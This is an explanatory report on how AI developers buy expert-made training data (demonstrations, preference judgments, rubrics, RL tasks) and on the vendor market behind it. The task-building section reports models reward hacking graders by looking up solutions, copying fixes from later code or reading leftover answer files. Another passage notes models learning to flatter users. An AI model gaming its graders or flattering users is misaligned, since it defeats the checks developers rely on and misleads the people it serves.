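# Paid expert human data as an input to frontier AI capability

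## What are experts paid to make for AI developers?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, buy a good deal of their training material from people with professional or scholarly knowledge of a field. Doctors, lawyers, former bankers, programmers and physicists write example answers, choose between a model's answers, draw up marking schemes and set practice problems. The material they make or judge is called expert data. Much of it passes through vendors such as Surge AI, Mercor, Scale AI and Handshake, which recruit the experts as contractors and sell their work to a few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

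### The two stages of training

A language model starts out as a large set of numbers that produce gibberish. During pre-training, the developer runs a vast body of text through the model, mostly web pages, books and computer code, and adjusts the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) defines the stage similarly, as training on a large corpus with the language-modeling objective. Nobody has to mark up the text, because the next word on the page is the right answer, so developers can use far more text than any staff could read. The model picks up a great deal of grammar and fact this way, but that does not make it a useful assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page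 is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training, and most expert data enters at this stage. Later practice built on the method that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used to train a model called InstructGPT. Contractors wrote answers to prompts (the instructions or questions a user types in), and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes attempts, receives a score for each and shifts toward whatever scored well. The second model's predictions served as the scores. Contractors wrote answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers for about 33,000, which is tiny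 compared with a pre-training corpus and small enough for people to do by hand.

### The products

The trade's vocabulary is loose, and one piece of work can serve several purposes, but five products account for most of what experts sell.

A demonstration is a worked example that an AI model learns to imitate. A former banker might work from a written brief to build a spreadsheet model of a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money. It matters how much of the work the example shows. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) illustrates gaps in training data with a nearly identical case, in which a developer may have plenty of finished financial models but nothing that shows, step by step, how a person builds one.

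A preference judgment is a person's choice between two or more answers to the same prompt. A physician might read two replies to a patient who asks whether chest pain can wait until morning, and mark the better one. Choosing an answer can be only modestly quicker than writing one. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser, contractors needed about 15 minutes for a demonstration and about 10 for a comparison. Comparisons took that long because judging a researched answer means checking it.

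A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a person or another model uses to score an answer. The Verge's feature *Feeding the machine* (2025) gives an example from a medical benchmark that OpenAI published. A user asks about an unresponsive neighbor, and an answer earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. The rubric has 16 further criteria. People who write rubrics told The Verge that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on one. People in the data industry, who have an interest in the number being large, said that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or about a year of full-time work for 500 people.

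An RL task is a prompt plus a grader, which is the test, program or judging model that scores each attempt. An RL environment is the software in which the model makes those attempts. Barber and Denain, who spoke or corresponded with 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give the example of an environment that copies a Bloomberg terminal, the data service that traders use. The task is to find the five-year compound annual growth rate of each company on a list, and the grader checks the figures against the correct ones. In another environment, which imitates Excel, the model has to turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One such imitation can support hundreds of tasks, though coding tasks more often have a separate environment each.

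The two halves of this work need different people. Building the copy of the terminal is mostly software engineering. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that making the tasks depends more on knowledge of the field and skill at prompting than on knowledge of machine learning. Mercor's sales page, *Frontier data for frontier AI*, describes a similar division, starting with a realistic world full of data, followed by the tools a model needs to act in it, and then the tasks and the checks on them.

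A good task is also reusable. A developer can train on it with RL, hold it back as a test, or let a model attempt it many times and keep the successful attempts as demonstrations. Vendors often do not know which of these a customer does.

### Project Mercury

The best-documented example of this kind of expert work comes from banking. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025), a Bloomberg report republished by Fortune, describes an OpenAI project code-named Mercury. More than 100 former investment bankers, from firms including JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, worked on it along with some MBA students at Harvard and MIT. They earned $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models for transactions such as restructurings and initial public offerings.

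Applicants had almost no contact with people. A chatbot interviewed them for about 20 minutes about their résumés, and they then took a test on financial statements and a modeling test. Those hired as contractors had to submit one model a week. They were told to write the prompt in simple terms and then build the model in Excel by the industry's conventions, down to the width of the margins and the italics on percentages. A reviewer sent back comments, and the contractor fixed the faults before the work went into OpenAI's systems.

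At that pace, a hundred contractors produce about a hundred models a week, which is a small amount of data by the standards of machine learning. El Chmouri doesn't say how many hours a model takes, so the price per model can't be calculated from the hourly rate. Documents that Bloomberg saw support the account of the project and its members, but the pay, the weekly quota and the hiring steps come from one unnamed person. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed only the general practice, adding that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay the experts.

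El Chmouri does not say what OpenAI did with the bankers' spreadsheet models, but later writers have filled in details. Forethought, for instance, describes the models as training demonstrations. That may well be right, but a plain-language prompt paired with a corrected spreadsheet would serve equally well as an RL task with its reference solution.

### From crowd workers to task builders

For most of the history of machine learning, developers looked for the cheapest people who could do the job. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, let companies post small tasks that required no expertise, such as tagging photographs or transcribing speech. Workers usually earned a few cents per task, and the service reportedly had more than 500,000 workers at its peak, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*.

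Language tasks were harder to outsource. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers bought preference judgments about sentiment and summaries through Scale AI. Neither task required specialist knowledge. Each judgment was a choice among four short texts, so guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with Scale's workers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

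One response was to use fewer people and choose them more carefully. *WebGPT* used 56 contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree, and five of them supplied about half of the data. InstructGPT used about 40, whom OpenAI found through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI. OpenAI screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for the ability to identify harmful output. It did not screen for professional knowledge, which the prompts seldom required. Typical prompts were requests for a story about a bear at the beach or for ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and a careful general reader can judge the answers to those.

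Once models could give plausible answers to medical, legal and programming questions, readers without expertise in those fields could still tell which answer read better, but not reliably which was correct. *Feeding the machine* reports that in early 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor, then a young staffing agency, for 1,200 software engineers because developers wanted to teach their chatbots to code. Many crowd workers were also using language models to do their tasks, according to a 2023 study cited in The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, and developers gain little by paying people to pass on a chatbot's opinion. Amazon scheduled Mechanical Turk to close on September 30, 2026.

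Preference judgments have inherent weaknesses that better-qualified judges did not fix. A choice between two answers gives very little information about why one is better, and a model can learn to get its answers chosen by flattering the user. According to *Feeding the machine*, models trained on experts' preferences often gave answers that sounded more expert but were still too unreliable to use.

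Experts' work shifted from judging answers to setting problems after OpenAI released its o1 model in late 2024. OpenAI trained o1 with RL on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check, and Barber and Denain date the current wave of RL training to that model. Checkable problems give a model clear feedback on every attempt without a person grading it, but they create a new demand for people to supply the problems. Mathematics and code came first because their answers are easiest to check. By the time of Barber and Denain's interviews, the growth was in office tasks, such as filing an expense report or updating a customer database.

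Much professional work can't be checked as simply as code, which either runs or doesn't. Whether a legal brief is good depends on the client, the court and the purpose. To get around this, the industry has lawyers and consultants write rubrics that break "good" down into items a grader can check. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the developer Cohere, doubts that this will work in general. She told The Verge that RL needs a single measure of success and works badly when values conflict. Vendors' accounts lend her view some support. They report the strongest demand in software engineering, followed by finance and consulting, and say that law has so far been harder to verify.

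Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, finds the same sequence in Surge AI's products: labeled datasets until 2022, preference judgments and rubrics until 2024, and environments since then. Its explanation of the sequence is less convincing than its dates, because it connects the second stage with o1, and InstructGPT had used demonstrations and preference judgments more than two years before o1 appeared. By August 2026, Surge was marketing RL environments as its biggest product.

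New products have added to the old ones more than they have replaced them. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, says that demand for every type keeps rising, though his company has a commercial interest in saying so. Credentialed experts have not taken over all data work either. In a Bloomberg report of October 2026, which Báo Mới's *Doanh nghiệp AI chi tiền mua chất xám của bác sĩ* summarizes in Vietnamese, the sociologist Antonio Casilli argues that highly paid experts take part in only a small share of projects and that ordinary workers in precarious conditions still do most of the labor. The figures that vendors release are not enough to test his claim. Experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform, but Prolific does not disclose what share of the tasks they do. Expert work also did not always replace crowd work, because some tasks needed a doctor from the start. The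 same report describes a radiologist, Anu Brixey, who began marking medical images for AI training about four years before it was published, including heart scans on which she picks out calcium deposits.

### Neighboring inputs

Expert data is easy to confuse with free web text, licensed archives and user logs. People write web text for their own reasons, usually without thinking about training a model. A licensed archive, such as a newspaper's back catalog, exists before the developer pays for it, so the fee buys access rather than new work. User logs are a by-product of people using a system. InstructGPT depended heavily on them, since most of its prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and its RL stage used 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels.

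The line between hiring experts and licensing existing data is not always clear. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes developers who hire people from an industry when its companies won't share their records. According to the article, Mercor learns how a bank does its work from people who used to do it. The article also says Mercor advertises for startup founders who can authorize access to a large production codebase, which is closer to licensing an archive, even though it goes through a vendor of expert labor.

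Expert data differs economically from other AI inputs because each new piece takes additional hours from someone with scarce training. Web text already exists, logs accumulate as the user base grows, and computing power, or compute, grows with spending on chips and electricity. So it matters a great deal whether capability depends on expert labor that more compute cannot replace.

People close to the trade tend to say that AI progress depends on expert data. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* calls the expert-data business a core determinant of growth in AI capabilities. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, claimed while announcing a funding round that demand for specialized knowledge compounds as models improve (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026). Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told The Verge that if the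 developers are right about the future, the need for human data will fall as performance rises. According to *Feeding the machine*, the opposite seems to be happening so far, and developers are spending more on data than ever. Forethought says that gaps in data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, but expects them only to slow the acceleration that might follow.

Rising spending on expert data is consistent with both views, because a developer will buy more whether the data has no substitute or is just cheap compared with its other expenses. A better test would be to double a developer's compute while holding its experts' hours fixed. If the model improved about as much as it would have with both doubled, compute could substitute for expert hours. If it improved much less, the growth in expert hours would limit how fast capability could rise.

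## How does an expert's work change a model?

Training adjusts numbers called the model's weights. For each batch of training material, software computes a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly by the material's standard. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Demonstrations, preference judgments, rubrics and RL tasks set different standards, and the amount of training developers get from an hour of expert time varies greatly depending on which they buy.

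### Demonstrations

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so it also assigns one to any complete answer, namely the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If x is the prompt and y is the expert's answer, the loss is

loss = −log P(y | x)

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss on an expert's answer as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. Suppose the answer is three tokens long and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying them gives the whole answer a probability of 0.36, so the loss is 1.02. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, the answer's probability rises to 0.77 and the loss falls to 0.26. The same arithmetic applies to real answers, which run to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

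Developers use the same loss in pre-training, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When training on an expert's answer, however, the software computes the loss only on the answer, not the prompt, and changes the weights in steps that are typically ten to a hundred times smaller. A banker's spreadsheet model therefore changes the weights through the same basic process as a random web page, and the developer is paying for its higher quality.

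The formula makes the expert's exact wording the target, so an equally good answer in other words gets no credit. It also doesn't weight the parts of an answer by importance. If a discount rate and a turn of phrase are equally improbable, they add equally to the loss, even though only a wrong discount rate would ruin a valuation. A demonstration also contains no examples of what to avoid.

The advantage of training on good examples is that it needs no grader. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that training on a single good example is more practical when good examples are easy to produce and reliable grading is hard. A founder told them that developers behind the frontier lean toward this method because large-scale RL is difficult to run.

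### Preference judgments

To learn from a physician's choice between two answers, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of a judge picking answer A over answer B depends on the gap between their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is three points ahead wins 95%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these win rates, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

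Nobody observes these scores, so the developer trains a second model to estimate them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. This reward model is usually a language model whose final layer is modified to output one number. Its loss is −log P(chosen over rejected). The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the physician's chosen answer two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores that answer two points below. In the second case, the update pushes the two scores toward the right order. The finished reward model can score answers that no physician has read, as RL requires.

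The reward model only approximates human preferences, and RL tends to exploit its errors. If training goes on too long, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse by human judgment. Developers limit this by subtracting a penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, and a constant, β, scales it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, gets rid of the separate reward model. It starts from the same objective, reward minus penalty. Lambert works through the algebra, which shows that the model that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

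P_start(y | x) × e^(r/β)

where P_start is the probability under the starting model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r = β × log [P(y | x) / P_start(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. Write g for the logarithm of the ratio in brackets, which measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. The loss is then

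loss = log (1 + e^−β(g_chosen − g_rejected))

At the start, both g's are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. A known flaw is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two g's, so it also falls when both answers become less probable, provided the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

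A developer using DPO can train on the same judgment twice. Banerjee and colleagues first trained their models on the chosen answers as ordinary demonstrations, then ran DPO on the same answers paired with the rejected ones.

Developers still discard much of what the expert knows. Labelers often record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which answer won. A physician who thinks the losing answer could kill someone then contributes the same label as one who finds it slightly wordy.

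Preference data also has to arrive at the right time, since it works best when the answers come from the model in training. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The buyer and the vendor use the first batches to sort out the instructions, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Human-written demonstrations are less urgent because they don't depend on the current model's answers.

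### Rubrics

A rubric records the reasons that a preference judgment leaves out. In an invented example, a patient missed yesterday's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks what to do today. A physician writes five criteria, and a grader checks two answers against them.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to skip the missed dose and take today's at the usual time | +7 | met | not met |
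| Advises telling the clinic that monitors the patient's blood | +5 | met | met |
| Names warning signs that need urgent care | +5 | not met | met |
| Asks whether the patient has missed other doses | +3 | not met | met |
| Recommends a double dose | −8 | not met | met |
| **Total, out of a possible 20** | | **12 (0.60)** | **5 (0.25)** |

Answer B is the more thorough of the two but dangerous. Without the last criterion, it would score higher, 0.65 to 0.60. If that criterion deducted 1 point instead of 8, the two answers would tie. So the ranking depends on the physician knowing which mistake to anticipate and how many points to deduct for it.

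That last criterion, with its −8 points, comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025 and the best-documented case of experts writing rubrics. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, largely generated by models. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

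Negative criteria, which describe content to avoid, catch real mistakes. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and graded the AI-written summaries above the search results. About 30% of the criteria that applied were negative. Where a physician had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made that claim.

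Adding up points lets an answer make up for a serious fault with enough minor virtues. *ClinConsensus* deals with one version of this problem by giving no credit to an answer that meets too few of its 30 criteria. Lambert gives an example of another approach, a rubric that labels some criteria as hard rules and others as principles.

HealthBench is a test, but developers can use the same kind of score as the reward in RL. Lambert considers it established that this improves models' scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. Training this way requires an automatic grader, since no physician can mark millions of attempts. HealthBench's grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which OpenAI checked by comparing its judgments of whether answers met certain criteria with physicians' judgments.

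Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed the data from that check, which consisted of 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians, usually two for each combination of answer and criterion. OpenAI had reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for the grader. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well a grader identifies the criteria that answers meet and those they miss. It is a better guide than accuracy here because the physicians' verdict was "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always gave that verdict would be 77% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1, against 0.681 for physicians compared with one another.

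So the grader does about as well as a physician, but that is a lower standard than it sounds, because physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. Stricter vetting of the physicians wouldn't help much, because differences between individuals accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers hardly changed the disagreement rate. Better-specified questions might help more. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when it was clear, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Borgohain and Mariathas could explain only a small part of the disagreement this way, though.

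The check also covered only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 marks criteria written for a single case, like the one about warfarin. Grading errors matter more in RL than in a test, because training will push the model toward whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

### RL tasks and the pass rate

A common method of training on RL tasks, group relative policy optimization, comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The model attempts the same task many times, and the software compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

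advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an attempt with a positive advantage more probable and one with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Scores can also fall between 0 and 1, so the two warfarin answers would have scores of 0.60 and 0.25.

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts and 2 succeed. The mean score is 0.031 and the standard deviation is 0.174, so each success gets an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.18. The table gives the results for other pass rates. Its last column shows the sum of the absolute values of the group's advantages, as a share of the largest possible sum.

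| Successes in 64 attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Total push, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | +7.9 | −0.13 | 25% |
| 2 | +5.6 | −0.18 | 35% |
| 32 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 100% |
| 45 | +0.65 | −1.54 | 91% |
| 62 | +0.18 | −5.6 | 35% |
| 64 | 0 | none | 0% |

If all 64 attempts fail or all succeed, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task and the computing used for the attempts is wasted.

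This is why task buyers care so much about difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the model may become able to solve the 0% tasks later in training. A task can be retired once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

The formula explains the lower limit but not the upper one, because at 70% the total push is still more than nine-tenths of its maximum. A better reason to retire the task is that every attempt takes computing time, and the model has more left to gain from a harder task.

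Published training recipes are stricter. Lambert reports that many developers of open models kept only problems that the starting model solved 20 to 80% of the time, measured over, for example, 16 attempts at each. The number of attempts may explain part of the difference. A task with a true pass rate of 3% produces at least one success in only 39% of groups of 16, but in 86% of groups of 64. More compute can therefore replace some expert time by letting a developer train on harder tasks without paying experts for new ones, but extra attempts don't help with a task that the model cannot solve at all.

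Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Doing so gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes, and critics have proposed leaving it out. A task with 2 successes in 64 would then exert about 12% as much total push as one with 32, instead of 35%. Lambert notes that this would give less weight to rare successes on hard problems, which may be what the model most needs to learn from.

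The method also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an AI builds a financial model correctly except for a mistake in the last cell, the update discourages the correct steps along with the mistake. Training separates the two only by comparing many attempts.

RL makes up for this by using each task heavily. According to Lambert, developers usually train on demonstrations once or twice, but in RL a model may attempt the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. An afternoon of expert work can therefore yield many thousands of scored attempts. But a task is useful only while the model's pass rate is neither too low nor too high, and a better model may pass it every time from the start. The software a task runs in lasts longer. In the industry newsletter article *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that developers reuse copies of websites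 to train later models.

### Making one RL task

Barber and Denain's Bloomberg terminal task, in which the model finds five-year growth rates, can illustrate how a task is produced. Suppose a former financial analyst is writing it and wants the revenue growth of six companies. The details below are invented, but the steps match those described by people in the industry.

The analyst first drafts a task by choosing the companies, writing the prompt and working out the answers. Kourabi and Patel say that contractors from the field design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward. One question might ask for the annual growth rate when revenue rises from 100 to 161 over five years. The answer is 10%, but a careless solver who divides the 61% increase by five gets 12.2%, so the question is useful for catching that mistake. The analyst must also decide whether to use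 a company's original figures or its later corrections, and say so in the prompt, because otherwise two competent people could give different answers.

A second analyst may then solve the task blind, working only from the prompt. If the results differ, either the answer key is wrong or the prompt is ambiguous. This step is expensive because it takes another expert as long as the job itself. It is most valuable for tasks that no model has solved, because a pass rate of zero could mean that the task is very hard or impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that a successful blind solve shows the task is possible.

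The task next needs a grader that accepts "10%", "10.0%" and "0.10", and rejects 12.2% and any answer that lists both figures as a hedge. Running the grader on answers known to be good or bad shows whether it does this. For a task with a rubric, the equivalent test is to compare the grader's marks with those of experts, as OpenAI did for HealthBench.

Even a grader that passes these tests can fail once a model starts training against it. Models have looked up solutions online, and in coding tasks they have found the fix in a later version of the same code. In the growth-rate task, a model could copy the answers from a file left there by mistake. Someone has to read the attempts that passed, check whether the model did the job, close any loophole and run the task again. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder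 said that it takes many rounds to achieve. They reported this even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

The last step is calibration, in which the vendor or developer runs a current model on the task 64 or 128 times. If the model nearly always succeeds, the analyst might make the task harder by adding a company that changed its accounting year or merged with a rival. If it never succeeds, the analyst can simplify the task or keep it for a stronger model. Changing the task may require solving it again and retesting the grader.

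Software already runs the attempts, scores them and counts the successes. Experts spend their time writing the task, solving it, reading suspicious successes and rewriting, so the first draft may be a small part of the total. Barber and Denain don't report how many hours each step takes. The usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task has to cover all of these steps, plus the quality checks that founders describe as the hardest part to scale up. In early 2026, people still wrote most rubrics, although some startups were trying to have models write them.

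Software can do nearly all the work of creating programming tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks built automatically from the code-sharing site GitHub. Its developers began with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and kept those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each project. The pipeline then accepted a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original number. Another project, SWE-smith, uses models to introduce bugs into working code and keeps each bug that makes a test fail. Kourabi and Patel expect that the leading developers use similar pipelines, and they report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from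 GitHub.

These pipelines save expert time mainly because programmers had already described problems, written fixes and added tests to confirm them, all in public and for their own reasons. Financial analysts seldom publish anything comparable, so an AI developer that wants growth-rate tasks has to pay someone to write the problem, the solution and the check.

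## How large is the market for expert data, and who buys?

Nobody publishes a reliable total for what AI developers spend on expert data. The vendors are private, and most of what outsiders know about their sales comes from leaked documents, investors and founders' posts. Adding up the vendors' latest figures gives roughly $7 billion a year in 2026, most of it from a handful of developers. The total is rough because the figures measure different things, though vendors and journalists tend to call them all revenue.

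### Gross, net and annualized revenue

Gross revenue is everything customers pay a vendor. Net revenue is what the vendor has left after paying its contractors. A run rate, also called annualized revenue, is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, the run rate can be far higher than the revenue of any actual year.

Mercor has the best-documented figures. According to financial documents seen by The Information, a technology news site, it had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, estimates the run rate at the end of 2025 at $760 million, more than twice that year's revenue. By June 2026 the run rate had reached $2 billion. If monthly sales had risen at a steady pace between those dates,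 first-half revenue would have been about $690 million, so either most of the growth came late in the half or June was an unusually good month.

In November 2026, Mercor's Brendan Foody claimed a run rate of $3 billion, based on gross sales of $250 million in the latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Mercor's gross revenue for 2026 will probably be lower, at about $2 billion, if sales hold at that level through December.

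Net revenue is much smaller, since contractors receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills. The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* calculates that Mercor keeps $600 million to $800 million of its $2 billion run rate. Micro1, a smaller vendor, must also keep 30 to 40%, since Inc. Russia, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives its gross run rate as $500 million and its net run rate as $150 million to $200 million. The same article reverses the split when it says micro1 keeps 60 to 70% of its gross revenue.

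Surge AI discloses the least of the large vendors. Contrary Research gives its 2024 revenue as $1.2 billion, but Sacra's *Surge AI* calls the same figure annualized. A 2025 figure of $1.4 billion deserves less trust than the others because it comes from a single article, *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026).

In the table, "revenue" without a label means that the source doesn't say whether the figure is gross or net.

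| Vendor | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $870M revenue | about $2B revenue expected, all business lines | none found | *Feeding the machine* |
| Surge AI | $1.2B revenue | $1.4B revenue | none found | Contrary Research; Moreau |
| Mercor | $35M run rate in December | $361M gross revenue (calculated); $760M gross run rate in December | $614M gross revenue, January to June; gross run rate of $2B in June and $3B in October | The Information; Sacra |
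| Handshake, AI training only | not yet in the business | $150M run rate in November | gross run rate of $550M in January, later nearly $1B | *Feeding the machine*; The Information |
| micro1 | none found | $100M run rate in December | gross run rate of $500M in August; $150M–200M net | Contrary Research; Inc. Russia |
| Turing | none found | about $300M run rate, exact date unclear | none found | Contrary Research |
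| Invisible Technologies | $134M revenue | none found | none found | Contrary Research |
| Prime Intellect | none found | none found | over $100M run rate in July | Contrary Research |

Handshake's figures show its run rate nearly quadrupling in two months, from $150 million in November to $550 million in January. The jump may look so large because the November figure was net and the January figure was gross. If Handshake kept 30 to 40% of its billings, as Mercor and micro1 do, its gross run rate in November would have been $375 million to $500 million, and the increase would be unremarkable.

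### Five million experts, or thirty thousand

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. He also wrote that Mercor had "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train frontier models.

Very few of the five million experts Foody claims can be working at any one time. Sacra estimates that over 30,000 contractors are active in a given week, which is 0.6% of five million, and that Mercor had hired over 100,000 in total. These counts are probably older than Foody's claim, but sales data also suggest that few are working. If two-thirds of the $250 million that Mercor billed in its best month went to contractors, at the company's disclosed average of $85 an hour, it paid for about two million hours. That is full-time work for some 12,000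 people, or less than 25 minutes each for five million. The network is best understood as a list of people Mercor could approach. Its size affects how quickly Mercor can staff a project in, say, maritime law, but is a poor measure of how much expert labor developers are buying.

The same caution applies to other vendors' headcounts. Surge claims more than a million workers, Turing claims three million developers, and Handshake claims 18 million students and alumni, but one person could be counted in all three.

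Contractors who do get work get it irregularly, because a vendor can add people when a project begins and drop them when it ends. Longreads summarizes a feature in The Verge by Josh Dzieza, who spoke with dozens of contractors, including lawyers, scientists and writers. A screenwriter described the work to him as "the gig economy to the very extreme." Some contractors earn decent money, but they need speed, luck and the right expertise.

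Contractors also work under confidentiality terms. Before starting work for Mercor, they sign an agreement to keep the work secret and sign away their rights to it. Surge recruits through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, whose website doesn't mention Surge. The secrecy protects customers' training methods, but it makes it harder for contractors to compare terms and for researchers to find out what experts produce.

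Several lawsuits allege that vendors misclassify workers as independent contractors when the law would count them as employees with rights such as overtime pay.

- A class action against Surge in San Francisco, public since May 2025, was still under way in August 2026, according to Contrary Research. Surge says it has no merit.
- Workers sued Mercor and OpenAI together in California in October 2025. They also allege that Mercor made them install intrusive monitoring software on their own computers. Contrary Research described the litigation as active in early 2026.
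- Scale faced a suit in California over unpaid wages as of late 2025.

None of these cases appears to have produced a ruling on whether the workers are employees. A ruling for the workers could raise the price of expert data, since vendors would owe payroll taxes and benefits on top of hourly pay.

### A few large customers

In the first half of 2026, Mercor earned about $560 million, or about 91% of its revenue, from companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and other products. All other customers accounted for about $55 million. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

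Sacra attributes Surge's growth mainly to about a dozen frontier developers. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, an eighth of Surge's revenue, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending even more on RL environments alone, over $1 billion in one year.

Chinese developers buy from the same vendors. Contrary Research reports that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, or around 7% of a $7 billion market. No export controls apply to this trade, although the American government restricts sales of advanced chips to the same customers. The Chinese vendor market looks small by comparison. In *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*, Osawa puts one prominent vendor's orders at $30 million.

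Mercor has forecast that startups and large companies outside AI will bring in more revenue than foundation-model developers by 2028, and that developers' share will fall below a third by 2030, according to 茄子's (2026) Chinese summary of the documents, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Its fundraising material names Citi, Blue Owl and Ramp as customers, and Foody said in November that it had more than 100 customers. But Mercor made these forecasts while raising money, when investors were worried about its dependence on a few developers, and the 91% is the only share measured so far.

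Dependence on a few buyers has badly hurt a data vendor before. Appen, an Australian company that supplied labeled data to an earlier generation of AI systems, got 80% of its revenue from Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon. Its market value fell from over $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by late 2025.

### Meta's investment in Scale AI

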